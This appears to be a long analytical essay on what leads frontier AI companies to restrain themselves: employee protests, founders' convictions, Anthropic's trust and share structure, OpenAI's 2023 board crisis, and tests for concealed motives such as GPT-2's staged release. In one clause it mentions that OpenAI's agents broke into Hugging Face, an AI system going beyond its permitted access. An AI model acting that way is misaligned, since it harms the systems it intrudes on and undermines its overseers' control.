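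In September 2017 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI tools to analyse drone footage under Project Maven. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract, and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). On June 1, 2018, the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that the company would not renew the contract. Google then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

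Google gave up less than the headlines suggested. It served out the contract until March 2019, and it kept pursuing a much larger Pentagon cloud computing deal until October 2018, when it withdrew, saying that the work might conflict with its principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications.

Staff pressure is still a good explanation for the Maven decision, since Greene announced it to employees after months of protest. But City A.M.'s *Google backtracks over controversial military drone project Maven* reports that Greene also cited a public backlash, so concern for Google's reputation may have contributed. Internal records of how many more resignations managers expected would help distinguish the two explanations.

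Eight years later, Google signed a contract allowing the Pentagon to use its models for classified work. About 600 employees had objected in a letter to the chief executive. They used the language of a professional norm, writing that their "proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its most dangerous uses, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026). Google signed the contract on the day the letter became public and agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request, as The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports.

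*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports interviews with current and former employees who thought staff had lost much of their leverage. They blamed layoffs, the prospect that AI would replace engineers, and Google's closure of its internal mailing lists and social network after Maven. Some employees did not know about the letter.

This looks like what the bargaining-power explanation predicts, since staff still objected when jobs were scarcer but managers no longer gave in. A smaller share of staff also objected. The 4,000 signatures of 2018 represented nearly 5% of the roughly 85,000 people Google's parent company employed that spring, while the 1,000 or so that the later letter eventually collected represented about 0.5% of the roughly 190,000 it employed at the end of 2025. The norm may have weakened, or staff may have found it harder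 to organise or more dangerous to sign.

Several other things had changed. In 2018 the contract was small, although leaked emails suggested that Google hoped it would grow from about $15 million to $250 million a year. By 2026 OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing them. Companies therefore had more to lose by refusing, whatever their staff thought.

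The labour market is also an imperfect explanation. Most signatories of the 2026 letter worked on AI, and companies were still competing fiercely for the best AI researchers while laying off other engineers. If the signatories' skills were scarce, managers had reason to listen to them, unless the managers doubted that many would leave.

OpenAI is a useful comparison because it hired from much the same labour market. Its own Pentagon deal in early 2026 led to dissent among employees, the resignation of at least one senior employee and a customer boycott. According to Nolan, Altman called the deal "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Google's deal attracted much less public attention, and Google made no similar concession. This suggests that the objections of OpenAI's staff got much of their force from its customers or the publicity.

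### OpenAI's exit agreements

Staff can also affect a company by telling outsiders what they know, even if they are easy to replace. OpenAI discouraged this until May 2024. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, citing an investigation by the news site Vox, reports that the company's exit agreement barred former employees from ever criticising it or admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars.

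After Vox published its first report, Altman apologised on May 18 and said he had not known about the threat to people's shares. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that leaked documents signed by Altman and other executives cast doubt on this. On May 22, executives answered employees' questions about the terms at a meeting. The next day OpenAI confirmed that it had removed the wording from its standard contract and was releasing most former employees from it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

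The order of events suggests that staff pressure alone did not cause the change. Departing employees had been seeing the agreement for some time, but OpenAI abandoned it only after outsiders knew about it. Current employees may still have mattered, because the reports gave them a reason to fear for their own shares. Altman's apology came before the staff meeting, so the meeting can explain at most how far and how fast OpenAI went afterwards.

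At least one former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already objected. He left in April 2024 and refused to sign, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said that it had never cancelled anyone's earned shares and never would. Bargaining power can't explain his refusal, since he had already left and could no longer threaten to quit.

That June Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that employees were among the few people who could hold developers to account while governments did not, and that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mostly cover illegal acts. They asked companies to make four commitments:

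- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding earned financial benefits
- to provide an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to support open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. AI researchers were in great demand in 2024, so they could probably have found other jobs, but they evidently still feared the consequences of being identified. Being hard to replace gives an employee less power when her employer controls shares she has not yet received. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticizes the signatories for accusing OpenAI of recklessness while offering few details, but people bound by confidentiality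 agreements would be expected to do roughly that.

California has since turned part of the second request into law. SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risks from retaliation if they report serious dangers, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. A developer in California that has tolerated such reports since January 2026 may therefore be doing so only to comply with the law.

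### The Pacing the Frontier statement

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Google replied only that it was committed to developing AI safely. The two endorsements are weak evidence that staff pressure worked, because Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer were among the signatories. Endorsing a request to the government also required little of the companies. Anthropic had already said in June that the world should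 have the option to slow or pause AI, so the statement cannot have caused that position.

thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count of signatures by company, using staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Estimated staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

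The differences may reflect the views of each company's staff, but a chief executive's signature makes it safer for employees to sign, and perhaps slightly awkward not to. The count at Anthropic therefore can't show how many employees would have signed against their chief executive's wishes. The low overall share of employees who signed doesn't show that most disagreed, since the organisers seem to have focused on senior people.

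The personal comments are better evidence of a norm. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like developers to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government gets involved. Dean Ball of OpenAI said that failing to plan for a slowdown would be "negligent", the word a court might use for a doctor who falls below her profession's standards. The next step would be for researchers to say what they would refuse to do if no plan appeared.

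In each of the cases above where an employer gave up something of value, journalists, customers or the wider public were also pressing it. Staff may sometimes win without that outside pressure, but a manager who quietly drops a plan after three engineers object rarely makes the news. Minutes of release meetings and records of cancelled projects would be better places to look for such cases.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

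Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on September 8, 2026. He had been at Anthropic for four months, two short of the six that employees must stay before they receive any shares. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he said he no longer had anything to gain by raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he kept some financial interest in the industry. But his decision to leave Anthropic before receiving shares is hard to explain by money, and he was also leaving the industry.

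Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would have to cut corners if the race went on. His resignation is therefore evidence about one researcher's standards and expectations, and much weaker evidence about how Anthropic had behaved.

He also compared his two employers, according to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken the risks to heart, while people at Anthropic understood them well but thought they had to build the technology first because nobody else would act responsibly. If he is right, an investigator cannot assume that a strong sense of professional responsibility leads to restraint, because some of Anthropic's researchers seem to have concluded that responsible people should build the technology quickly.

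As one researcher with four months' service, Coxon had almost no bargaining power, but his resignation announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day. Four days after the announcement, Amodei published the essay in which he first called for pacing the frontier. Martin counts the resignation among the events that brought the debate into the mainstream. It may also have changed what Anthropic did, depending on when Amodei wrote the essay. If his drafts from August already included the promise to admit outside evaluators, the resignation affected at most the timing.

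Coxon urged other researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions. This would turn individual objections into collective bargaining, which has a better chance of working. Resigning weakens opposition inside the company because it removes one of the people most likely to object. William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate committee in written testimony that he had resigned because he "lost faith" that the company would make responsible decisions by itself (Saunders, 2024). If enough such people leave, those who remain will be more comfortable with the company's choices, and its managers will face less resistance.

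### Do recruits spread safety practices?

Amodei gives the most optimistic account of staff power. He claims that rivals become much more interested in a practice once recruits say it is why they chose Anthropic. He thinks people underestimate such effects because they are implicit and decentralised.

thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite a practice only to show that they fit Anthropic's culture. Suppose 20 of 100 recruits really came because of the practice, and half of the other 80 say that they did. A rival hears about it from 60 people and thinks it three times as important as it is.

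A practice can spread, at least for a while, even if rivals are wrong to think it helps with recruitment. A rival that copies it and recruits no better will eventually notice, and may then drop it. If candidates do care about the practice, the rival should start to win back some of the people it was losing, and keep the practice. Anonymous surveys of candidates, including those who turned Anthropic down, would show whether they care.

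The last step needs checking too, because a rival can become "more interested" in a practice without adopting it. Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies. An investigator could ask him for one example, then compare the date when recruits reported their reasons with the date when the rival changed its policy. The mechanism also requires candidates with more than one offer, and fewer recruits have that in a slump.

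### Shares that reward speed

Many employees of frontier developers own shares, so they gain financially when the company grows faster. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026 at valuations above $1 trillion. Martin argues that the likely market reaction gave the companies a strong reason not to slow down, even if their concern about safety was sincere. Employees who owned shares had much the same reason.

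The shares probably discourage resignations more than they discourage support for a delay. Suppose a researcher will receive shares worth $2 million if she stays, and a six-month delay would reduce their value by 15%. She would lose $300,000 if the delay went ahead, but the full $2 million if she resigned. She may well sign a petition for a slower pace and then keep her job when managers ignore it. Managers who know this will take her signature less seriously.

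This financial pressure can weaken with time, because employees who have sold shares can afford to leave. Companies that go public commonly stop staff from selling for about six months. Anthropic began trading on November 19, 2026, so a restriction of that length would end in about May 2027. If unsold shares have been keeping worried researchers in their jobs, more of them should leave once they can sell, and a higher proportion of departing researchers should cite safety than before. Some people with no safety concerns would also leave once they were rich, so the reasons people give will matter more than the number of departures.

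## Testing leaders' convictions and the boards meant to protect them

Managers can replace a researcher who objects to an unsafe release, but a founder who controls the company can refuse to release the model. Several founders of frontier developers say they believe AI could cause a catastrophe that would kill them and their families along with everyone else. If they mean it, they have a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on customers, courts or staff. Because they believe the catastrophe would kill them too, they would consider damage beyond what would bankrupt the company, which a company that cares only about profit ignores.

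This explanation predicts restraint that costs more than the business it protects, continues where outsiders can't see it, and survives pressure from investors or officials. It also predicts that care will vary with the type of harm. A founder who fears extinction should be strict about biological weapons but may be no more careful than anyone else about copyright, so Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors is poor evidence that its founders don't fear a catastrophe. A founder who cares about strangers in general, and not only about disasters that would reach her too, should also take care over smaller harms.

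### Why the same belief can justify speed

A founder who fears catastrophe may decide that she has to build the technology before someone less careful does. In a 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy think tank, Dario Amodei explained that he and his co-founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020 because they thought its leaders weren't taking the dangers seriously (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). They then founded Anthropic, which added a competitor to the race to build AI.

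The same reasoning shaped Anthropic's governance. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the company's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains that the founders thought Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales.

A sincere founder would refuse to wait if she thought waiting would raise the total risk of disaster. Suppose the founder of Larkfield, an invented company, thinks the chance of disaster is 10% if her company builds the most powerful AI first and 30% if her rival does. She has a 60% chance of finishing first. A delay for more testing would cut Larkfield's own risk to 6% but also cut its chance of finishing first to 40%. The total risk is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18% without the delay and 0.4 × 6% + 0.6 × 30% = 20.4% with it, so she should not delay.

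If she put the rival's risk below 18%, the delay would make the world safer. Her decision therefore depends on how reckless she thinks the rival is, and she has a financial reason to think the worst. In an interview for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the technology policy scholar Sarah Kreps describes Silicon Valley as a set of echo chambers where people sincerely believe their work is for the good of humanity.

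One way to test a founder's belief that careful developers should lead is to see whether she applies it to rivals. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. A founder who holds this belief should be willing to name a rival she would help and say what would make her do it. If she always concludes that her own company is the careful one, her belief gives outsiders little basis for predicting restraint.

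### Whose values, and whose money

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole distinguished three kinds of good corporate conduct in *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2010). The first makes money in the long run, because managers resist a quick profit that would hurt the company later. The second serves the values of investors, customers or employees who are willing to give up some money for the company to do good on their behalf. The third serves the values of managers or directors at the shareholders' expense.

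Only the third kind depends on what the leaders believe. It also means that an act can be expensive for a company but cheap for the person who chose it. Amodei held about 245 million shares at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Judging by the company's market value on November 30, that is a little under 2% of it. If a delay cost Anthropic $1 billion, his own holding would lose roughly $19 million. He and the other founders have also promised to donate 80% of their wealth, so his personal loss would be about $4 million. (He may care a great deal about what the donations achieve, in which case the rest of the loss matters to him too.)

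Investors may also have agreed to give up some profit. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic warned them in its prospectus that its decisions may conflict with their "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Someone who bought the shares after reading that warning has accepted some sacrifice, which moves the company's restraint closer to the second kind.

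### The first Claude

Amodei's best example of a costly act is a delay that few outsiders could have seen at the time. He told the think tank's audience that Anthropic put off releasing its first Claude model by roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure how safe the model was and didn't want to start a race. He thought the delay had "real commercial consequences" but set the company's culture.

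ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users within two months, so Anthropic may have missed a very large opportunity by holding back its release. The company also had no public reputation to protect yet, and no pending law would have punished a release. By the tests derived earlier, this is stronger evidence of conviction than almost anything else a frontier developer has done.

The account has weaknesses, though. Amodei was answering a question about whether Anthropic's mission was just marketing, so he had a strong reason to choose a flattering example. He also cited the company's record of keeping to its scaling policy, but Anthropic dropped that policy's central promise less than a year later.

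An older document, Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), supports part of the story. In it, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It had since started to deploy the model, it said, because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had become smaller. This fits a wish not to start a race, because the deployment began only after the race had. It also fits the competition explanation, because the restraint ended once a rival had released a similar product.

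It is also uncertain whether Anthropic would have released the model sooner under leaders with different convictions. In 2022 it was a small research company with no established sales business, and it might not have been ready to serve millions of users even if it had wanted to. Its largest early investors included Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, who both funded work on AI safety, so the delay may have served their values as well as the founders'. The most useful evidence would be messages from the summer of 2022 about whether to release the model. If staff mentioned a shortage of engineers or computing power more often than a race, Amodei's account would be much less convincing.

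His other example is easier to check because Anthropic published the results. The company paid a team from its early days to study the internal workings of AI models, a field called mechanistic interpretability. He says this work had no commercial value for about four years. It probably helped with recruitment, but rivals could use it for free, so a company that wanted only the commercial benefit would have had little reason to fund it for so long.

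### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 is a better test than the first Claude in one respect, because several rivals faced nearly the same choice within a few months. The Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 and later demanded the right to any lawful use of Claude. In a public statement, Amodei wrote that officials had also threatened to force the company to drop its limits by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. He replied that the company could not "in good conscience accede to their request".

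In the statement, he argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to stay within the law would therefore still have allowed the surveillance he feared. He also wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove necessary for national defence, but that present models weren't reliable enough to control them, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them. If his reasons were sincere, the limit on weapons should last only until he thinks the models are reliable enough, and the limit on surveillance should last until the law changes.

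xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Anthropic's deadline, and said that it contained similar red lines. Google signed in April. This supports the baseline assumed earlier, that a company in Anthropic's position that cared only about profit would have signed.

Anthropic lost the contract, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The supply-chain label was a larger danger because it could drive away companies that do business with the military. When Anthropic sued over the label in March, its finance chief told the court that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, although the company had a reason to give a high estimate because it was seeking relief.

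The rush of new customers after the refusal weakens the evidence that Anthropic acted from conviction only if its managers expected those customers. Claude's standard paid plan cost $20 a month, or $240 a year, so Anthropic would have needed about 830,000 new subscribers to replace a $200 million contract in one year, and more than eight million to replace $2 billion. A manager who thought the government was bluffing could have expected enough good publicity to justify the financial cost of refusing. One who took the threats seriously could have expected that only by counting on an extraordinary response from the public or a large gain from corporate customers.

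Anthropic also kept its limits after the government applied the label. But by then it had new customers to lose, so this is weaker evidence of conviction than its original refusal.

Staff pressure could explain the refusal almost as well as conviction. Many of Anthropic's researchers chose the company for its caution, and Amodei may have expected to lose them if he gave in. Knowing what he told colleagues in the last days before the deadline would help separate the two explanations. I still think conviction is the best single explanation, because the government's threats were so unusual that nobody could have reliably estimated the damage they would do, and a manager guided mainly by profit usually avoids that kind of risk.

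Conviction can also explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and refused the Pentagon in the same week. Amodei could have made both decisions for the same reason if he thought that pausing alone would hand the lead to careless rivals, but that refusing to assist surveillance would not slow Anthropic's research. But a belief that can justify both holding back and pressing on needs stricter tests than the other explanations. An investigator should ask a leader in advance which conditions would make the company stop, then check whether it stops when they arise.

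### Writing conviction into a company's charter

Founders can change their minds, run out of money or leave. Anthropic has tried to deal with this by organising itself as a public benefit corporation, which requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

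The public benefit corporation form protects directors who want to hold back more than it compels those who don't. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted by Ortutay, gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the public's interests as well. But under Delaware law, the public can't sue over how directors balance those interests against shareholders' profits. Only shareholders with a large enough holding can, and few of them will sue a company for favoring profit.

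When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it acknowledged that the legal form allows directors to consider the public but doesn't make them answer to it. The Trust was supposed to fill that gap. Its five trustees have no financial interest in the company and hold a special share that lets them elect and remove some of the directors. Under the original plan, they would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, a majority.

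Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, but according to Morley and colleagues, they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. They can request information from the company, which may refuse for reasons such as customer confidentiality. They also receive advance notice of certain major decisions, but the notice doesn't give them the power to veto those decisions.

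The Trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to elect directors willing to do so. Anthropic designed the Trust for extreme events, such as a choice between testing a model for catastrophic risks and being first to market, and didn't expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. An investigator should therefore credit the Trust with a routine delay only if there is evidence that the trustees took part in it.

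### Is the Trust powerless?

Critics noticed early on that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic did not give the required percentage in its announcement. If a few big investors held enough votes, they could remove the trustees' powers as soon as the trustees used them, and the threat alone might deter the trustees from using them.

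Anthropic answered that the Trust was an experiment that might need correcting, and that the required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained power. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, also told Time magazine in 2024 that Amazon and Google held no voting shares, so they could not help form the supermajority. This was a reasonable response to concerns about those two investors, but excluding their shares gave everyone else's votes more weight, including the founders'.

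The share listing of November 2026 made the founders' power explicit. According to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a commentary by a corporate lawyer, the first draft of the prospectus left control with the Trust and gave the founders no special share. A later draft added the share that gives them a majority in most votes. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it. If they can't agree, its votes are cast in the same proportion as everyone else's. The share has no expiry date but disappears once most of the founders have gone.

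The cover of the prospectus describes the directors elected through the Trust's share as a majority of the board, but Ortutay reports that the Trust elects only three of the seven directors on its own. Other shareholders, in practice the founders, elect another three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. The trustees therefore need the founders' agreement to get a majority, which under the original plan they would eventually have had by themselves.

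That committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, as The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports. Stock exchange rules normally require such committees to be independent, but they exempt companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the Trust's formal power over the board. That power therefore allows a founder to help decide who fills the seat the Trust needs most.

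thezvi also concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees get their votes on such matters through another class of shares, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This gives more weight to people who have given up money, who may care more about the mission than the average shareholder. They may also be the people most loyal to the founders.

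The trustees' choices matter as much as their powers. thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The makeup of the board's safety and risk committee supports that reading, since its members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Both may be good at questioning managers, but neither built a career on testing AI models, so they will depend heavily on what the company's own staff tell them.

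The listing therefore does much more to protect the founders' convictions from shareholders than to protect the public if those convictions change. Board members will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. When most of the founders leave, the Trust should have much more influence over the board. But if powerful AI arrives within a few years, as Amodei expects, the founders will probably still be in charge.

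### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023 the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI tried to remove the company's chief executive against the wishes of nearly everyone else. The board's members owed their duty to the organisation's mission, that AI should benefit humanity, and not to investors. On paper, they had more power than Anthropic's trustees have ever had, because they could fire the chief executive themselves.

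They did so on November 17, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave staff and investors almost no further explanation. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no vote on the board, but it supplied the company's computing power. Within three days it had offered jobs to Altman and to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although he had voted to fire Altman.

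*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days after his dismissal and that most of the directors who had removed him left. The directors could legally have refused to reinstate him, but they might then have controlled a company with no staff, while Altman rebuilt it inside Microsoft under a board that owed its duty to shareholders.

The employees had several reasons to sign. The dismissal endangered a planned sale of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion. Many admired Altman. They also had little reason to side with directors who would not tell them what he had done. Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave much easier to carry out because it removed most of the usual risk of quitting. Nobody can say how many would have signed if the board had published a detailed complaint, or if the share sale had already taken place.

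The evidence is mixed on whether the episode was a fight over safety, as it is often described. A law firm's review, which OpenAI's new board commissioned, found that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust and not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. Both accounts can be true, because a board that can't trust what it hears about safety can't oversee it. The crisis is good evidence of how little a board can do alone, but much weaker evidence that the directors were trying to slow AI down.

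### OpenAI's structure since 2025

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors. When those directors decide safety and security questions, they must consider only the mission and ignore the shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety and security committee can order the company to hold back a model.

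| | Anthropic after its listing | OpenAI under the 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The Trust elects three of seven and the founders in effect elect three; the last needs both | The foundation appoints all of them |
| Power over a release | The Trust has none directly | The foundation's committee can stop it |
| Who chooses the overseers | The trustees, after consulting the company | The foundation's own board |
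| Main weakness | The founders can keep the Trust from gaining a majority | Nearly the same people sat on both boards |

OpenAI's arrangement looks stronger on paper, particularly the power to stop a release. But when it began, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and people who have approved a launch as company directors are unlikely to block it as foundation directors. The one director who sat only on the foundation's board was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. The two attorneys general required at least one more such director within a year.

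Under either structure, staff could still threaten to follow a dismissed chief executive to another company, which is how the board was defeated in 2023. Suppose Anthropic's trustees wanted to stop a release that the founders supported. Their three directors would need the vote of the seventh, whom they couldn't replace without the founders' consent. If all four voted to dismiss Amodei, he could leave and invite the staff to join him. Amazon and Google, which also have no votes, could offer them jobs and computers, as Microsoft did in 2023. Anthropic has agreed to spend more than $100 billion on computing from each of them, so both would have a strong interest in who ran the company.

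The trustees' best protection would be the support of the staff. To build that support, they could explain to employees, before a crisis, what would make them act, such as a release that the company's own tests show to be dangerous. OpenAI's directors did not prepare in this way. If the company's confidentiality rules prevent the trustees from doing so, an investigator should give the Trust little weight in predicting what Anthropic will do.

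## Testing for concealed motives

Leaders who attribute a delay to their convictions may have acted for another reason. Someone who alleges a concealed motive accepts that the company held back but argues that something other than the stated reason decided the matter. An unmentioned motive doesn't qualify if the company would have held back for the stated reason anyway. If Larkfield, the invented developer, said it was holding its model back to repair a security flaw, and would have done so even without a chip shortage, then the reason it gave was true and it only left out the shortage.

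Managers who deliberately hide a motive usually leave some trace, because they have to agree on what to say, but managers who hide it from themselves may leave none. *The Elephant in the Brain* (Simler and Hanson, 2018) argues that people often hide selfish motives from themselves, partly because it is easier to deceive others when you believe what you are saying. When managers have done this, their private messages only repeat the public reason, so a pattern across several decisions is better evidence. If Larkfield's executives worry about safety mainly in months when chips are scarce, the shortage is probably influencing the worry.

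Decoupling is a different accusation because the company only appears to hold back. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal policies because outsiders expect them, then keep them separate from their daily work. If Larkfield announces a safety review but releases its models without waiting for the results, there is no restraint to explain. An investigator can establish this from dates and records without knowing what anyone was thinking.

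### Four alleged motives

Critics most often accuse AI developers of the four motives in the table. Each predicts something that a real concern about harm does not.

| Alleged motive | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The company announces the danger loudly, and picks dangers that make its product look powerful | It holds back quietly, or reports that the danger was smaller than it thought |
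| Shortage of computing power | Limits cover every use and end when new capacity arrives | Limits cover only dangerous uses and remain after capacity arrives |
| Rules that burden rivals | The company supports only rules it already meets | It supports a rule that could stop its own products |
| Protection of trade secrets | The company cites safety when it withholds harmless information | It publishes its methods and withholds only what is dangerous |

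Sometimes a company admits the less flattering motive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report gave competition and safety as reasons for leaving out the model's size, training data and computing power. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told a journalist that competition was the more important reason at the time. The secrecy may still have been bad for the public, even though OpenAI disclosed the motive.

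Three comparisons help to test these predictions. The first compares a company's public explanation with what its managers told each other in the same week. The second compares its speeches with its lobbying, where the text of a proposed amendment usually reveals more than the amount spent. The third compares the date a limit ends with other events at the company. A limit that ends on the day a data centre opens suggests a shortage of computing capacity, while one that ends when a safeguard passes its tests suggests a safety motive.

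The last comparison is between what a developer tells different audiences. It might tell officials that a model is too dangerous for its rivals to build, and tell customers that the same model is entirely safe. But officials and customers ask different questions, so the investigator should look for statements that can't both be true, rather than differences in emphasis.

### What greenwashing research offers

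Research on pollution offers a way to tell an honest account from a flattering one. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, a working paper they later published with Yanhua Zhou, Marquis and Toffel studied the environmental reports of 4,750 public companies based in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. They looked for selective disclosure, in which a company reveals its relatively harmless effects and leaves out the worse ones.

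One thing to look for is an accurate report that omits the main sources of harm. For example, a hypothetical factory that emits ten pollutants and reports eight appears to be 80% transparent. But if the two missing pollutants cause 70% of the damage, the report covers only 30% of it.

More damaging companies were less likely to disclose selectively, particularly in countries where they faced more scrutiny and more exposure to global norms of openness. This supported the prediction that they might be less selective because they attract more attention from campaigners and getting caught could hurt them badly. It was also plausible that they would be more selective, since they have more to hide.

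If AI developers behave in the same way, the companies that critics watch most closely may give the more honest accounts, and a quiet company deserves more suspicion than it gets. The method is harder to apply to AI because nobody has a complete list of a model's dangers to compare with what the developer reports. An investigator can still separate the reported dangers that advertise the model, such as brilliance at hacking, from those that don't, such as a failure of the company's monitoring. A developer that wanted only publicity would report many dangers of the first kind and few of the second.

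### GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it would not release the full model because people might use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) instead of the full model's 1.5 billion. It also withheld the training data and code. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November.

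Some researchers thought the decision was wrong whatever the motive. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), which appeared the next day, argued for releasing the model. Others questioned the motive. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work and spreading fear.

The timing fits a wish for publicity fairly well. Since 2017, OpenAI's founders had been discussing how to raise billions of dollars. In March 2019, a month after the announcement, OpenAI set up a company that could take money from investors, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The announcement included impressive samples and a note that OpenAI was hiring. But OpenAI would probably have announced a model this good anyway, so the timing is only weak, "straw-in-the-wind" evidence of that motive.

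OpenAI's actions after the headlines faded are better evidence. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company negotiated research agreements with four outside institutions, which studied bias, extremist misuse, the detection of machine-written text and people's susceptibility to it. OpenAI also watched online forums where people organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, but little sign that anyone had the skill or the plans to do it. It concluded that less skilled attackers were a less immediate threat than it had thought, and that media coverage of its announcement had prompted the talk.

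A company that wanted to look dangerous had little reason to publish evidence that its model was seldom misused. By November, though, OpenAI needed to justify releasing the full model, and this evidence helped it do so.

Protecting trade secrets is a weaker explanation, because OpenAI published a technical paper in February, shared the larger models with its partners and eventually released the full model. It also acknowledged from the start that other researchers could reproduce its work. Solaiman and colleagues report that students at Brown University reproduced it and published a similar model. They also report that a student in Munich planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers.

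OpenAI's reason for withholding GPT-2 seems to have changed before it released the full model. Other groups had released larger models by the autumn, so withholding it protected the public much less. OpenAI said openly that it had kept to its schedule anyway to give other developers a complete example of a staged release, so in the last few months it was mainly trying to establish a practice.

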